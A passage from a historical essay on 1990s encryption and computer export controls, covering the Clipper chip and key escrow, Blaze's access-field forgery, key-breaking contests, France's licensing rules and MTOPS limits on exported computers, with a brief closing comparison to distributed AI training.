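The cost to American companies was much harder to establish. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses for 1993 at $160 million, while another trade group estimated that year that $6–9 billion in revenue was at risk. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its estimates ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products bought specifically for security, to many tens of billions, counting everything that might include encryption.

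Much of the disagreement was about what counted as a lost sale. A foreign customer who never asked an American company for a bid may have been put off by the export rules or by the price. If a company lost an order for Lotus Notes, a program for sharing work within an organisation, because the program's encryption was too weak, the loss could be counted as the value of the whole program or only of the encryption. Customers bought Notes to work together, but it could not have competed without encryption.

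The German company Brokat is an example of how a small restriction could cause Americans to lose a larger market. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European internet-banking market, according to a 1998 government advisory report that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The report does not establish that Brokat would have failed without the American rules, but it makes the companies' fears credible.

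The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It also wanted the government to promote the widespread use of cryptography, because American businesses and citizens needed protection too.

### What made software hard to control

The committee thought that the government could control encryption machines much like other munitions. Somebody has to build each machine, and it has to cross a border. If customs officers stop 99 out of 100 smuggled machines, the buyer gets only one, but if they stop 99 out of 100 smuggled disks, he can make as many perfect copies as he likes from the one that gets through. A disk holding an encryption program also looks like any other disk, and the program can be sent over a telephone line. Because the program runs on an ordinary computer, officials also could not watch for purchases of rare parts, as they can with nuclear weapons.

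Even perfect enforcement at the border would have had little effect on foreign programmers, who could write their own versions of the ciphers from published papers. American companies could also lawfully sell a program without encryption to a foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell the product from a country with looser rules. Vermeer concludes more generally that controls on things without a physical form are often necessary but rarely enough.

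Officials extended the controls to some software that contained no encryption, to stop foreigners from adding their own to American products. The State Department and the NSA treated a program as an encryption product if it had a socket, a standard connection where users could plug in their own encryption module, although the regulations did not mention such programs. One company told the committee that it was reluctant even to divide its software into separate modules, in case a skilled user replaced the encryption part. But programmers were beginning to build general-purpose connections that could take a module for almost anything, including file compression and backups. The committee found it very difficult to see how the government could justify refusing to license all of those.

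## 1993–1999: the Clipper chip, key escrow and limits on domestic use

The export rules did not stop American companies from selling strong encryption to Americans, and in 1992 AT&T announced a device that offered it. The Telephone Security Device 3600 fitted between a telephone's base and handset and used DES, with its 56-bit key, to encrypt calls to anyone who had another one. Officials feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative with built-in access for the police, and AT&T agreed to switch to it. Kalat (2020) adds that FBI director William Sessions had phoned AT&T's chief executive to request the change. AT&T agreed on the condition that the new system would become a national standard. The government then had to keep to AT&T's production schedule, which left no time to build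 public support.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced a system built around an encryption chip called Clipper. Officials called the arrangement key escrow, because third parties would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it only for an authorised wiretap. Citizens would get stronger encryption than DES while the police kept their wiretaps. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalls in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin) that Vice President Al Gore remarked that the other options required unsatisfying compromises and that key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

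### How the chip worked

Clipper used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and kept secret. Its keys had 80 bits, 24 more than DES keys, so there were about 17 million times as many possible keys. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards), required manufacturers to put the cipher in hardware that resisted attempts to read it out. If the cipher had been public, any programmer could have written a version without the spare key. But the secrecy also kept outside researchers from checking the cipher, except for a small panel of civilian experts whom the government allowed to see it. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

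The system used three kinds of key. The two telephones on a call set up a new session key each time and encrypted the conversation with it. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent unit key. All the chips that could communicate with one another shared a family key.

The government split each unit key into two shares and gave them to two agencies, which Kalat identifies as NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. Each share was as long as the key itself. A computer recovers the key by comparing the shares bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, shares of 1011 and 0110 give the key 1101. Someone who has only the first of these shares learns nothing about the key, because each of the sixteen possible second shares would give a different one. A corrupt official would therefore have needed an accomplice in the other agency.

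This protection depended on careful work when the chips were made. In a briefing for the White House, Sessions (1993) described how two people would each generate a random number on a separate laptop and carry it on a floppy disk to a workstation in a guarded room at Mykotronx, the company that supplied the chips. The workstation would produce the unit keys from the combined numbers, and staff would then destroy the disks. Sessions warned that anyone who stole the list of keys could listen to the calls it protected.

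Before two chips could exchange encrypted speech, they had to exchange an access field (officially the Law Enforcement Access Field) of 128 bits. It held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that the receiver can detect changes. The chip encrypted all of this with the family key. An authorised wiretap then went as follows:

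1. The police obtained a court order and intercepted the call along with its access field.
2. They decrypted the access field with the family key, which gave them the serial number of the chip.
3. They sent the serial number to the two agencies with proof of their legal authority.
4. Each agency returned its share of that chip's unit key.
5. The police combined the shares and used the unit key to decrypt the session key.
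6. They used the session key to decrypt the call.

A court order covers a limited period, but a device's unit key never changed. Once the police had the key, they could technically decrypt any other call they had recorded from that device, unless some further safeguard prevented them.

### Blaze's test of the access field

The scheme depended on callers sending a genuine access field. To enforce this, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted one. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside was the right one.

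Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, tested this check on a prototype card for personal computers, which contained a more advanced chip from the same family. The NSA had given him the card and agreed that he could publish his findings. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reported that a sender could forge an access field by trial and error. The sender's computer generated random 128-bit strings and tested each one on the sender's own card until the card accepted one.

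A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so a random string passes about once in 65,536 tries. Each try took Blaze's equipment about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take about 42 minutes on average (65,536 × 0.038 seconds). About half of all searches would succeed within 29 minutes. Blaze calculated that sixty cards working together would bring the average below 45 seconds.

The receiver's chip accepted the forged field and decrypted the message normally. A wiretapper who opened the field would find a valid checksum, but the serial number and session key would be random bits, so neither escrow agency could help. Blaze built a program for storing encrypted files that worked this way. It searched for a valid forgery in the background, so the user hardly noticed the delay.

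The flaw gave people who exploited it more privacy than the designers intended, but it did not break Skipjack or let anyone read other people's messages. It was of little use for telephone calls, which Blaze thought were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence, because few callers will wait 42 minutes for a connection. It was more useful for e-mail, faxes and stored files. Two people who had both altered their software could avoid the search. The sender left out the access field, and the receiver's computer generated one and fed it back to its own chip.

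A longer checksum would have prevented the forgery. With 32 bits, the same search would have taken one card about five years, or sixty cards about a month. But the access field had no spare room, so the designers would have had to either enlarge it, which meant reworking much of the system, or remove something else from it. Blaze suggested leaving out 16 bits of the session key, which the police could find by trial in a few seconds. Other remedies would have made the system worse for honest users. If each check took two seconds, a forger with one card would need a day and a half, but every legitimate call would start two seconds later. If a chip destroyed itself after too many invalid fields, an enemy could disable it by injecting noise into the line.

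NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and that private use of it was entirely voluntary. The first claim was fair for telephone calls. But because use was voluntary, criminals who could buy or download a different cipher did not need to forge an access field. Only someone who wanted Skipjack in particular, or needed to communicate with people who used it, had a reason to forge one.

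*The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. The government kept promoting versions of key escrow for another three years, which does not fit well with some later writers' claim that the flaw ended key escrow. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that a sound mechanism would not have saved it.

### Why few people bought it

Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on Clipper, a device that sold for more than $1,000. This seemed cheap to the FBI, which paid about $2,000 for the secure telephones it already used, but it was a lot for a household or a small business. The chip accounted for little of the price. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives its initial cost as $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed.

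By the early 1990s, ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software, and even $26 for a chip was a lot compared with the cost of copying a program. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected the chip for this reason alone, even if people had trusted the government with the keys.

Foreign customers also objected because American agencies would hold keys that could decrypt their calls. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a law article on key escrow, warned that American products built to allow wiretapping could lose sales wherever a comparable local product had no such feature. The administration had promoted Clipper partly on the grounds that it would be easier to export. But under the administration's own standard, the chip was still subject to arms-export rules, and exporters were told to consult the State Department.

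The government tried to create a market by buying the devices itself. Sessions's briefing set out a plan to buy 9,000 of them for about $9 million, probably with money the Justice Department had seized from criminals. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note to a photograph of the device, that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

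Nvidia has since cited Clipper as a precedent against building controls into AI chips. But nobody had to buy Clipper, so its commercial failure is poor evidence of how controls required on every chip would fare. It does show that people will not pay extra for a product that works against their own interests when they can easily get an alternative.

### From key escrow to key recovery

Officials next tried to make escrow more attractive to companies. In 1995 they proposed commercial key escrow, under which a company could export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved private organisation held the spare keys. In July 1996 the White House announced a broader version, called key recovery, in which trusted private parties would hold the keys and customers who lost their own could get them back. Jarvis and Martin report that Bruce McConnell, co-chair of the administration's committee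 on encryption, recalled that the government marketed this as something everybody would want, because people lose keys.

In October Gore added an incentive. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys, such as DES, if they promised to develop key recovery. The licences ran for six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. After the two years, companies could export keys longer than 40 bits only with key recovery.

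Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery technology, and it later grew to more than fifty. Its size was weak evidence of success, because the companies had received an immediate commercial benefit in return for a promise. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA, wrote in *The New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later said that some members had wanted to help, while others had just not wanted to refuse a government proposal.

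Key recovery also needed the support of other governments, because if only American products had it, foreign customers could buy products without it elsewhere. France supported the American position at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds. The OECD's 1997 policy paper did not endorse escrow. In October of that year the European Commission rejected escrow, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

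Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had taken part in the dispute and asked them why the government gave up. Most gave the main credit to industry, especially its argument that escrow would drive away American companies' foreign customers. McConnell, who was close to the decisions, agreed, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought court rulings and public anger about privacy had ended the policy.

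Interviews held more than twenty years later are fallible evidence, and Jarvis and Martin had approached 55 people to get these eleven. Several of the eleven had campaigned against escrow and had an interest in how the story is told. But Baker had been on the government's side, and he too thought the commercial argument was decisive in combination with the privacy campaign. He was less sure that the commercial argument was correct. He suggested that a company could have sold escrowed products in Turkey with the keys held there, under the control of Turkish courts. In his recollection, nobody examined the industry's claim closely, and nobody would have trusted the NSA's view of the market.

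### The 1997 report on key recovery

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, among them Diffie, Rivest, Schneier and Blaze, published the most thorough technical criticism of the policy, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). It examined what any system would need to meet governments' demands, rather than concentrating on flaws in one design. Governments wanted the police to have secret access to both messages and stored files, at any hour and almost anywhere in the world. American rules required agents holding keys to answer a request within two hours.

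They first argued that customers did not want the same thing as the police. A company that loses the key to an encrypted file may lose the file, so it has a reason to keep a spare. But if the key to a telephone call fails, the callers can set up a new one. Companies therefore had almost no demand for spare keys to calls and other communications, which were the keys the police particularly wanted. Companies also preferred to keep spare keys on their own premises, with people they knew, and did not need to hide a recovery from the employee concerned.

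Spare keys also take away a protection called forward secrecy. Two telephones can create a key for a single call and destroy it when the call ends. After that, nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the telephones. Key recovery has to preserve some method of decrypting the recording, and somebody has to guard that method for as long as the police might ask for it.

The organisations holding the keys would be tempting targets for thieves, spies and corrupt employees. Splitting each key between two escrow agents would reduce this danger but at least double the agents' costs, and the police would still end up with a complete key that someone could steal. Thieves might also obtain keys through false requests. The United States had more than 17,000 law-enforcement agencies, and an escrow agent would have two hours to check that the officer was genuine and that the court order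 was valid and covered the right person and dates. If officers proved their identity with digital signatures, a thief who obtained an officer's signature key could use it to request many more keys.

Abelson and colleagues thought that by 2000 such a system could cover thousands of products and millions of users. They cited an estimate of 100 million internet users by that year and expected most of them to encrypt regularly. They doubted that anyone knew how to build the system securely and thought it might cost many billions of dollars. Their argument is strongest against a universal system. They acknowledged that a company that keeps spare keys to its own files avoids most of these problems.

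The report did not estimate how often keys would leak, or weigh the harm against the crimes that wiretaps might solve. A government could accept its entire account of the risks and still think they were worth taking. Jarvis and Martin argue that this is why technical criticism had at most a minor influence on the decision. Jim Dempsey, one of their interviewees, gave the report more credit, saying that it stopped the government from asking people to trust that officials knew what they were doing. Dempsey worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, the industry-funded group that had coordinated the report.

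### Proposals to restrict encryption at home

The United States never banned the domestic use of encryption without a spare key, but the FBI wanted such a ban before the public had heard of Clipper. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 FBI report that proposed prohibiting any cryptography the police could not decrypt in real time. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained further documents to the same effect under the Freedom of Information Act and cites them in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. Meanwhile, the administration told the public that escrow was voluntary.

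Several bills, including the Anti-Electronic Racketeering Act of 1995, would have restricted encryption within the United States. Some would have done so indirectly, by treating anything posted on the internet as an export. Under those bills, an American who posted an encryption program without a spare key would have broken the law even if only Americans downloaded it.

Congress came closest to a ban in September 1997, when the House Intelligence Committee rewrote the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill. The original bill was meant to confirm that Americans could use and sell any encryption, and to loosen export controls. The committee replaced everything after the opening words (*House Report 105-108*, 1997). Davidson's *House Committee Passes Domestic Controls* reported at the time that members approved the new version by voice vote behind closed doors. It would have banned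 encryption products that did not give the police "immediate access to plaintext", meaning the readable message.

Manufacturers and importers would have had until the end of January 2000 to comply. Sellers who broke the rule could have faced five years in prison, and network companies would have had to ensure that the encryption they offered also complied. Industry and privacy groups lobbied hard against the change. Two weeks later the House Commerce Committee rejected it and sent the full House a different version, with dissenting views from some members. None of the versions became law.

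The proposed ban put its main duties on companies that made, sold or carried encryption. It would not have removed the copies of PGP already on home computers. Like the export rules, it would probably have worked by determining what encryption came with ordinary software. That may have been enough for the FBI, if most criminals used whatever came with their telephones and computers. But Congress never passed the ban, so there is no direct American evidence of whether the government could have enforced it.

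The FBI's case rested on a prediction by its director, Louis Freeh, who told a Senate committee that encryption without key recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and supported Clipper, later told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau had not been having much trouble with encryption at the time. In 2011 Blaze looked up the latest official count of criminal wiretaps and found that investigators had met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and that it had not prevented them from getting the evidence in any of them. The count leaves out wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear only noise, and it dates from before most messaging services encrypted everything by default. Still, the damage Freeh predicted had not appeared more than a decade after his warning.

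### France licenses private use

France went further than the United States and regulated the use of encryption itself. French law had long treated cipher equipment as war material, but a telecommunications law of December 1990 created a separate system for encryption. Anyone who supplied, exported or used encryption had to declare it to the government in advance if it only checked identity or detected tampering, and needed the prime minister's authorisation if it kept a message secret. Using PGP at home without permission was therefore illegal in France, though it was legal in the United States.

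The government relaxed the rule in stages:

- **July 1996.** A new law allowed people to use strong encryption without individual permission if an approved organisation held their keys. The decrees that set out how these organisations would work did not appear until February 1998.
- **March 1998.** The government freed the use of encryption with keys of up to 40 bits.
- **January 1999.** Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the limit would rise to 128 bits and that he intended to make use entirely free. A decree in March put the new limit into effect for most users.

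The 1996 law was France's version of key escrow, and Jospin abandoned it less than a year after the decrees that put it into effect. He said the law severely restricted encryption in France without enabling the authorities to fight crime effectively. The country also needed encryption for online commerce and privacy. He proposed replacing the licences with a power for courts to demand the readable version of encrypted documents, with penalties for refusal. France made refusal a crime in 2001 and removed the remaining limits on use in 2004.

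Jospin's explanation is the best evidence of why the policy changed, though a government abandoning a rule has reasons to call it useless. Outside pressure probably mattered too. By late 1997 the European Commission had rejected escrow, and French companies had to trade with firms in countries that did not require it.

France is the closest precedent for controlling what people run on their own computers. It shows that a democracy can keep such a rule in law for years, though not how many people obeyed it. Banks and software companies could be expected to apply for permission because they had lawyers and a business to lose, but a private user who downloaded a program had little reason to apply and was hard to find. The police might notice an encrypted e-mail crossing a network, but they would not see an encrypted file on a home disk unless they searched the house. The rule therefore probably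 burdened law-abiding users most, which fits Jospin's complaint that it had restricted encryption without helping much against crime.

### The wiretap law for telephone carriers

In October 1994, while Clipper was failing to sell, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which is still in force. It requires telephone carriers to build their networks so they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to the police when a court orders it. EPIC describes the FBI as a principal architect of both CALEA and Clipper.

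CALEA put the wiretap duty on carriers, which were limited in number and already regulated, and which owned the switches that every call passed through. A carrier that failed to comply could be fined up to $10,000 a day. Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. Customers did not have to buy anything or hand over a key. Any foreign rival serving American homes would have had the same duty, so carriers could not lose those customers to a competitor exempt from it.

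Even so, carriers and the FBI argued over the technical standards, and regulators postponed the law's deadline from October 1998 to 2000. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

CALEA also lasted because it required less than Clipper did. It gives the police a copy of the call but does not guarantee that they can understand it. A carrier must decrypt a customer's call only if it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. A caller with an unescrowed encryption device could therefore legally defeat the wiretap. The law's survival shows that a government can make telephone companies provide access to their own equipment, which is much easier than controlling what customers attach to the line.

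This kind of access has carried some of the dangers that Abelson and colleagues described for spare keys. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecommunications companies and copied, among other things, information subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

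## 1995–2001: numerical limits overtaken by ordinary computers

In the 1990s, American export controls limited keys in mass-market encryption software to 40 bits and required computer makers to get a licence before selling machines above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China. Computers became faster and cheaper so quickly that both limits soon went out of date. The 40-bit limit became harsher as exported software protected its users less every year, while the speed limit came to cover more and more ordinary computers that officials had never meant to control.

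### Key length and search time

Someone who tries the 2ᵏ possible values of a *k*-bit key one after another will on average find the right one halfway through. A machine that tests *r* keys a second therefore needs an average of 2ᵏ⁻¹ ÷ *r* seconds. The fastest single machine in the public key-breaking contests of the 1990s tested 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the formula gives:

| Key length | Keys tried on average | Average time |
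|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 36 quadrillion | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

A machine a million times faster would still need about 60 trillion years for the 128-bit key.

### Breaking keys with idle computers

A key search is easy to divide among computers. If one computer searches the first half of the keys and another searches the second half, they finish in half the time without exchanging data during the search. Programmers who wanted to show how weak the permitted keys were could therefore use whatever computers were idle.

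In July 1995 Hal Finney published a recording of a Netscape session that used the exportable 40-bit key, and challenged the readers of a cryptography mailing list to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, did so in eight days. His announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken*, reported that he had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search slightly more than half of the keys. *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, Clayton's survey of such searches, reports that a rival group found the same key at almost the same time, after searching more than 99.6% of the keys. Each session had its own key, so decrypting another would have taken Doligez's machines about eight more days.

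In January 1997 RSA Data Security, the company that sold the RSA cipher, offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit key on the day the contest opened. He used about 250 idle machines at his university, testing 100 billion keys an hour, and finished in just under three and a half hours (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). The decrypted message read "This is why you should use a longer key." It took 3,500 computers until 10 February to break a 48-bit key (RSA Data Security, 1997).

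RSA also set a contest to break DES, the government's own standard, whose 56-bit key makes the search 65,536 times as long as for 40 bits. Rocke Verser, a programmer in Colorado, organised a volunteer project called DESCHALL to attempt it. Volunteers installed a program that ran only when their computer was idle. It fetched a block of keys from a central server, tested them for about half an hour, reported the result and fetched another block. On 17 June 1997 a PC in Salt Lake City with a 90 MHz Pentium processor and 16 megabytes of memory found the key. The project had searched just under a quarter of the possible keys, with up to about 14,000 computers taking part in a day, according to the announcement reproduced in Gering's *DESCHALL Press Release* (1997).

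The export rules applied to DESCHALL's search program too, so its organisers let only people in the United States and Canada download it. A Swedish project open to anyone in the world started much later, but by the end of the contest it had searched more than half as many keys as DESCHALL.

Volunteers were lucky in the first DES contest but not in the second, when a group called distributed.net had to search almost 90% of the keys before succeeding in February 1998. McNett (1998) wrote in *The secret message is* that the group had proved it did not need luck. By then the volunteers' combined speed had reached 34 billion keys a second, about five times DESCHALL's peak.

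| Date | Key | Machines | Time | Share of keys searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Those of about 200 people | 32 hours | 47% |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | 3,500 computers | 13 days | 58% |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 computers a day | About 3 months | 25% |
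| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers' computers worldwide | About 40 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 22% |

### The DES-breaking machine

The first DES break did not persuade everyone that the cipher was weak. Gering complained that the announcement had emphasised how much work the search took, leading journalists to conclude that DES was safe. American officials also claimed that governments could not decrypt DES, or that decrypting one message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong.

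The machine was an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus, which describes the design, the chips contained more than 37,000 search units. Each unit tried keys on the encrypted message and passed on any that produced plausible text, and the PC then tested these candidates more strictly. On 15 July 1998 the machine found the key in RSA's third DES contest after 56 hours. It cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build, according to EFF. Most of the money went on one-off research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper.

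Custom chips had a large advantage over home computers even in a task that suited home computers perfectly. EFF's machine was more than twice as fast as distributed.net's volunteers had been in February, when they had the combined speed of about 22,000 new PCs. It could also work secretly in a locked room, which made it useful for reading real secret messages. Diffie pointed out in EFF's announcement that nobody could hide a vast collaboration over the internet, so such projects were no use for that purpose.

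EFF published the machine's complete design only as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have broken the export rules. In January 1999 the machine and distributed.net's volunteers worked together on RSA's last DES contest and won it in 22 hours and 15 minutes. By the end they were testing 245 billion keys a second (EFF 1999), and EFF's machine was doing more than a third of the work.

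### How long a key needed to be

Two and a half years before EFF's machine won its contest, seven specialists had calculated what such a machine could do. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) examined what attackers with different budgets could break using ordinary computers, off-the-shelf programmable chips or custom chips. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members had an interest in longer keys, paid for the meeting that led to the paper, but the paper included its arithmetic, so readers could check it.

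A hobbyist with a $400 card could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, at a cost of eight cents per key if the card ran continuously for three years. The same card would need 38 years to find a DES key. A company with $300,000 could find a DES key in 19 days with programmable chips or in three hours with custom ones. An intelligence agency with $300 million could find one every twelve seconds.

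To keep out that agency, they recommended keys of at least 75 bits, each of which would take it about 70 days to break. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, it doubles a little over 13 times in twenty years, and each doubling offsets one bit of key length. To allow for this, they added 14 bits and rounded the total up to 90.

EFF's $250,000 machine needed 4.7 days for an average search, about thirty times slower for its price than the paper estimated for custom chips. The comparison is a little unfair, because EFF also had to pay for the design. Clayton also thought the estimates for programmable chips were too optimistic. But a thirtyfold error changes the necessary key length by only five bits, and a designer who doubts the estimate can add twenty bits at almost no extra cost.

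Faster computers therefore never threatened people who were free to choose their own key length. The contests broke only keys of the lengths that the government had allowed companies to export or had chosen for its own standard. A few more bits made a great difference. In October 2001, four years into an attempt on a 64-bit key, distributed.net's volunteers had searched only 60% of the possible keys.

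### Export limits on fast computers

The second numerical limit applied to the computers themselves. Officials rated a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence for exports above a certain rating. They wanted to keep fast machines from governments that might use them to design weapons or break codes. Such controls were older than the encryption dispute. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate what they sold to the Soviet bloc, and until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed approval.

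By 1995, home computers had already forced officials to narrow the controls to the fastest machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how manufacturers around the world began making millions of small computers, too many for officials to track.

From January 1996 the rules divided the world into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first and needed no licence, while sales to countries in the fourth, such as Iran and Libya, were practically banned. The disputes were mostly about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. A civilian buyer there could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but for a military buyer the limit was 2,000. In August 2000 President Clinton replaced both figures with a single limit of 28,000. The limit then rose to 85,000, and in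 January 2002 to 190,000. The limit for civilian buyers had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months.

Apple's Power Mac G4 crossed one of the lower limits in 1999. Fast computers were on the Commerce Department's list, not the State Department's munitions list, although Freethink's account classes the G4 with munitions. The limits applied only to exports. An American could buy and use a G4 without asking permission, and so could a customer in Paris or Tokyo. The episode shows how quickly a home computer can reach a limit that officials chose for supercomputers, but not whether a government could have stopped people from using such a computer.

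### The controllability test

Earlier governments had often left the limit alone until industry complained loudly enough. Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that anyone could repeat. They argued that a limit makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a fast computer.
2. Some hostile or worrying countries have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
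3. Fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

The third premise is the test of controllability. Whether officials can keep track of a computer depends on its size, how many the manufacturer makes, how many companies make similar ones, how many dealers sell it, and how easily the owner can expand it. A company that builds a few room-sized machines a year knows where each one is, but nobody knows where all the desktop workstations are, and a buyer may be able to add processors to one after it has left the country.

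Goodman and colleagues used these features to calculate a lower bound, the performance below which controls would fail however much the government spent on them. They put it at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The upper bound, which came from the first premise, was the performance needed for the least demanding important military task above the lower bound. A sensible limit had to fall between the two bounds, so without a gap between them there was no case for a limit.

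In 1995 there was a narrow gap between the lower bound, which was the speed of computers that nobody could control, and the speeds needed for two groups of military uses. A group of weapons-research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations at about 10,000. The authors expected the lower bound to pass 7,500 by 1997 and 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the start of both groups. They suspected that most military uses of fast computers were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

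According to the Georgia Institute of Technology's listing, *Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for the changes that Clinton announced in October 1995. The limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers fits the study's analysis, but the limit of 2,000 for military buyers is hard to reconcile with it, because that limit was well below the study's estimate of what was enforceable and a foreign army has more reason than most customers to evade the rules.

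The study may have overstated how well the Cold War controls worked. It called them effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and identified few cases in which the other side had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, also conclude that CoCom broadly worked, but they describe a busy smuggling trade. In their account, the Soviet Union's larger problem came after the smuggling, when a truck factory, a tourist agency and several ministries might all compete for the same IBM computer. If they are right, some of the controls' apparent success was due to Soviet inefficiency, which an American rule could not guarantee.

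The second premise was hard to test. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer returned to the three premises in 1998, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, and concluded that neither they nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could make good use of a fast computer for a particular military purpose.

### Linked machines

The 1995 study largely set aside the problem that a buyer could connect many slow computers to make a fast one. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, addressed this problem and called the licensing system ineffective. Engineers had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS by linking computers made from readily available parts. Clinton had raised the limit for China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS four months before the report, but the limit applied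 to each computer separately, so a buyer could import any number of machines below it and join them together.

A research centre in India, a third-tier country, already had a cluster of this kind, and GAO printed a photograph of it. Another Indian facility, on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert equipment to weapons programmes, was advertising its own design for linking workstations. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

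Replacing the MTOPS measure would not have solved this. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three other ways to rate a computer, and none dealt with clusters, because all three still rated machines one at a time.

Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO, however, that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Its operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the computers, their disks and the archive. A manufacturer's supercomputer came with software for this, but the operators of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand. Evading the limit in this way therefore took extra labour and time, though GAO did not estimate how much.

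The government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS before ordinary computers had reached it, so cheap hardware did not force every increase. The White House justified this one by predicting that companies would soon be selling large numbers of servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO later checked with ten companies and found only one that had such a machine, IT World Canada reported. GAO also found that officials had relied too heavily on evidence from computer companies, which wanted to sell the machines, and from their trade associations. The report to Congress on the increase left out some of the military uses it was supposed to assess, a fault GAO had also found in earlier reports.

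### Dividing a key search and dividing AI training

The DES projects, in which volunteers with home computers broke the government's cipher, show that people can assemble an enormous amount of computing power without money or official help. This does not necessarily mean that volunteers could also train a forbidden AI model. DESCHALL recorded about 78,000 internet addresses in its few months, and the number of participants was still growing when it found the key. Curtin and Dolske, who helped run the project, noted in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (1998) that someone with fewer scruples could have hidden the search program in a virus and used people's computers without their knowledge.

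But a key search is one of the easiest tasks to divide among computers because, as Curtin and Dolske explain, each key can be tested independently. For most of the contest, their server was an old 486 machine on a 28.8-kilobit telephone line, and it could handle about 10,000 computers. With that many, each computer's share of the line was less than three bits a second.

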